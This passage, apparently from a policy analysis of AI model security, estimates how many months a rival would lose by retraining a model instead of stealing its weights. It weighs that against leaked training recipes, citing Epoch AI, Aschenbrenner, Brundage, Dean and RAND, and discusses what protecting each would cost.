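While a rival retrains the model, the developer keeps improving its own. Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) is one way to measure how far the rival falls behind. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored about 8 points higher. At that pace, the best models gain slightly less than one point a month.

The gap can also be measured in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that these grow about fivefold and threefold a year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. A rival that is *n* months behind therefore trails by a factor of 15^(n/12).

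| Rival | Lag in months | ECI points lost | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rival with weights and code | Up to 1 | Up to 1 | Up to 1.3-fold |
| Frontier laboratory | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 3- to 8-fold |
| Rich newcomer | 9 to 20 | 9 to 19 | 8- to 95-fold |
| State with domestic chips | 9 to 22 | 8 to 21 | 7- to 140-fold |

The laboratory's copy would be half a step to a full step behind, where a step is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The newcomer and the state could be more than two steps behind.

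The index is the better guide to what users would notice. Effective compute doesn't grow smoothly in practice, since developers sometimes release a model that took less computation to train than its predecessor, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5. The rate of one point a month is also rough because it comes from a single pair of models.

Each month of delay could set a rival back further if AI speeds up AI research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that companies' gains from using their own models for research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Banerjee describes a hypothetical model that makes AI research five times faster. If all progress sped up by that factor, a four-month lag would leave a rival behind by 20 months of progress at today's rate. The actual gap would be smaller, because progress also depends on how many chips a developer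 has, and faster research does not produce more of them.

### Does isolating the weights matter if recipes leak?

Known thefts suggest that recipes are more likely to leak than weights. In her Senate testimony, Toner listed three cases. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. In the spring of 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. By contrast, *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. Neither account would include undetected or undisclosed thefts.

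The Mercor case also weakens the argument that a weight file's size protects it, because four terabytes is more than twice the size of the 1.5-terabyte model. But Mercor is a supplier, and its systems may have been much easier to enter than a server that holds a developer's weights.

#### The case that secrets matter more

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to arguing that isolating the weights achieves little. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China. He expected algorithmic secrets to be worth as much as a cluster ten to 100 times larger, and thought they needed strong protection years before the weights did. He added that export controls had perhaps tripled the cost of compute for Chinese developers, while American companies were leaking secrets worth about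 as much.

Suppose the state with domestic chips would need ten times as much computation to reach the same abilities without the recipe. On its Huawei cluster, that run would take more than five and a half years, even at a utilisation of 0.35, compared with about seven months with the recipe. Keeping the recipe secret would therefore delay this rival by more than isolating the weights would.

But isolating the weights still has some value once the recipe has leaked, because the state would need nine to 22 months to retrain the model but could use stolen weights within weeks. Aschenbrenner's factor of ten can't shorten the lag further, since the recipe for the reference run already includes the secrets.

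The argument that isolating the weights achieves little is strongest when the rival is a frontier laboratory. In early 2025 Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main kind of model. If a laboratory is three months behind and would catch up by its own work, a recipe that takes four to nine months to follow doesn't help it match this model any sooner. Stolen weights would save it three months, so isolating them protects a three-month lead rather than the four to nine months that retraining takes.

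Aschenbrenner expected weights to become decisive once a model could automate AI research, because a country far behind could steal that model and use it to catch up. He also warned that the necessary security could take years to build, so developers should start before they have such a model.

#### The case that isolation still buys months

Brundage has nearly the opposite priorities. He thinks weights are the most realistic thing to protect strongly, because the files are large and almost nobody, including a company's own researchers, needs direct access to them. Algorithmic secrets are valuable only to someone with the computing hardware to produce or use better weights, and governments can control hardware more easily than ideas. Toner reports that the field broadly regards frontier weights as the most important thing for developers to protect.

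The numbers support this view for three of the four rivals. Isolating the weights delays the newcomer and the state by most of a year or more, and prevents the small group from training the model at all. It delays the frontier laboratory by less, but even four months would help a developer that sells access to its model or wants time to fix security flaws the model can exploit.

Open-weight models limit how long isolation works. If they keep trailing the best closed models by four to ten months, the newcomer, the state and the small group can all download a roughly equal model after that time, so the protection would end before the full retraining lag has passed. The small group would be held back for months rather than 46 years.

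That limit depends on companies continuing to publish their weights, and Epoch AI notes that companies change their minds. Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed, and Meta, once a leading advocate of open models, has backed away from them, though it reportedly still plans to release some. If the strongest open developers stopped publishing weights, isolation would keep small groups out for years. The delay would also be longer for abilities that open models lack, or for a model the developer had kept to itself, because open developers could not query it or learn from its release.

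#### What a recipe is worth over several models

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that thieves can reuse a stolen insight in every later model, which is the best argument against ranking stolen insights and stolen weights by their value today. Suppose a stolen technique saves a fifth of the computation in three successive training runs, each five times larger than the last. The savings are 0.2, 1 and 5 times the computation of the first run, or 6.2 times in total. Stolen weights would save the rival only the first run.

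This calculation depends on how long the technique stays secret and useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this its shelf life, and note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. If the rival would have discovered the technique before its second run, the saving would be a fifth of one run. The rival would also need enough hardware for the later runs, the third of which would take 1.25e28 FLOP. A frontier laboratory might have enough, but the state with domestic chips would need many times more, and a small group could only sell what it had stolen.

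A leaked recipe can do more lasting damage than stolen weights if the rival has a large cluster, though the damage takes longer to appear. Rivals without large clusters gain far more from the weights than from the recipe.

### What it costs to protect each

Dean expects secrets to be harder to defend than weights. In his AI 2027 forecast, he assumes that about 2,000 people at the leading American company have access to the most valuable secrets during 2026, and that up to 1% of them, or about 20 people, are leaking to a foreign government. He bases the starting rate of 0.5% roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project.

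In Dean's scenario, the United States reaches the highest of the five security levels for weights around the end of 2027, after about a year of government effort. It secures secrets to that level only in 2028, once AI systems do enough of the research that the company can cut access to around 100 people. He thinks that even among 200 people with access, at least one would probably be a spy or under coercion. AI progress is very fast in this scenario, so the dates are weaker evidence than the order in which he expects developers to secure weights and secrets.

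Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection for insights would involve, but don't forecast dates. The lowest two levels are ordinary good practice. At the third, a company bans personal devices for research and monitors staff behaviour, and employees start to notice the restrictions. The fourth adds limits on foreign travel and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company. The fifth bans remote work and requires living quarters on site and isolated buildings that can take years to approve and build. Completely isolating insights may not be feasible.

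The experts in the RAND study disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile, but even those who considered strong security necessary mostly agreed that it would hurt productivity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some improvements to the security of weights, such as securing hardware supply chains, are expected to take years.

Brundage explains that companies hesitate because they could not accept a security measure that slowed their research by half or drove their researchers to a competitor. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an online essay, also predicts that security strong enough to resist a state would slow research a lot. In *Situational Awareness*, however, Aschenbrenner argues that a 10% slowdown would be worth it for the country even if it hurt a single company.

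A 10% slowdown sets a developer back about 1.2 months a year, and a 50% slowdown sets it back six. Isolating the weights delays a rival frontier laboratory by four to nine months at most. In a rough comparison, the 10% slowdown could therefore be worthwhile if isolation prevented one theft every three years, but the 50% slowdown would set the developer back more in a single year than the low estimate of the rival's delay. Both percentages are examples, not measurements, and nobody knows how much isolating only the weights would slow a company.

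Brundage also proposes that security is sufficient when stealing the weights costs far more than recreating them. Repeating the reference run might cost $2.6 billion in compute, including repeated work. The most capable attackers in RAND's framework can spend up to $1 billion on one operation, so stealing the weights could still be cheaper than training a copy. Without the recipe, developing the model would take $6 billion to $14 billion in research compute. A leaked recipe therefore makes stealing the weights less attractive, because it lowers the cost of recreating the model, but theft would still save months.

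### A rival that steals both

With both the weights and the recipe, the frontier laboratory can use the model within days and apply the recipe to its successor. It can also load the stolen weights into its rebuilt software and check the answers, which quickly reveals faults that a document would not. And it can distill smaller models from the stolen model's full token probabilities, which customers usually don't see.

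The newcomer gains the most time from stolen weights. It can skip pretraining, rent chips for further post-training, and learn to train large models while it has a working one. The recipe also shows how the developer did the post-training, which the newcomer could not work out from the weights alone.

Stealing the weights saves the state from tying up its best cluster for nine to 22 months to train a copy. It could use those chips to run the stolen model or to train something new. But it would still need to pretrain a larger successor on the same slow hardware, so the theft would not keep it level with the developer for long unless the stolen model could speed up the state's research.

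Aschenbrenner's greatest concern is a state that steals a model capable of automating AI research. He argues that a lead of one or two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make such systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time for caution in the race. The developer would keep a lead of at least nine months over a state that had only the recipe and trained its copy on domestic chips, but that lead could shrink to a few weeks if the state also had the weights. The small group would gain almost nothing from the recipe, but it could run the stolen model.
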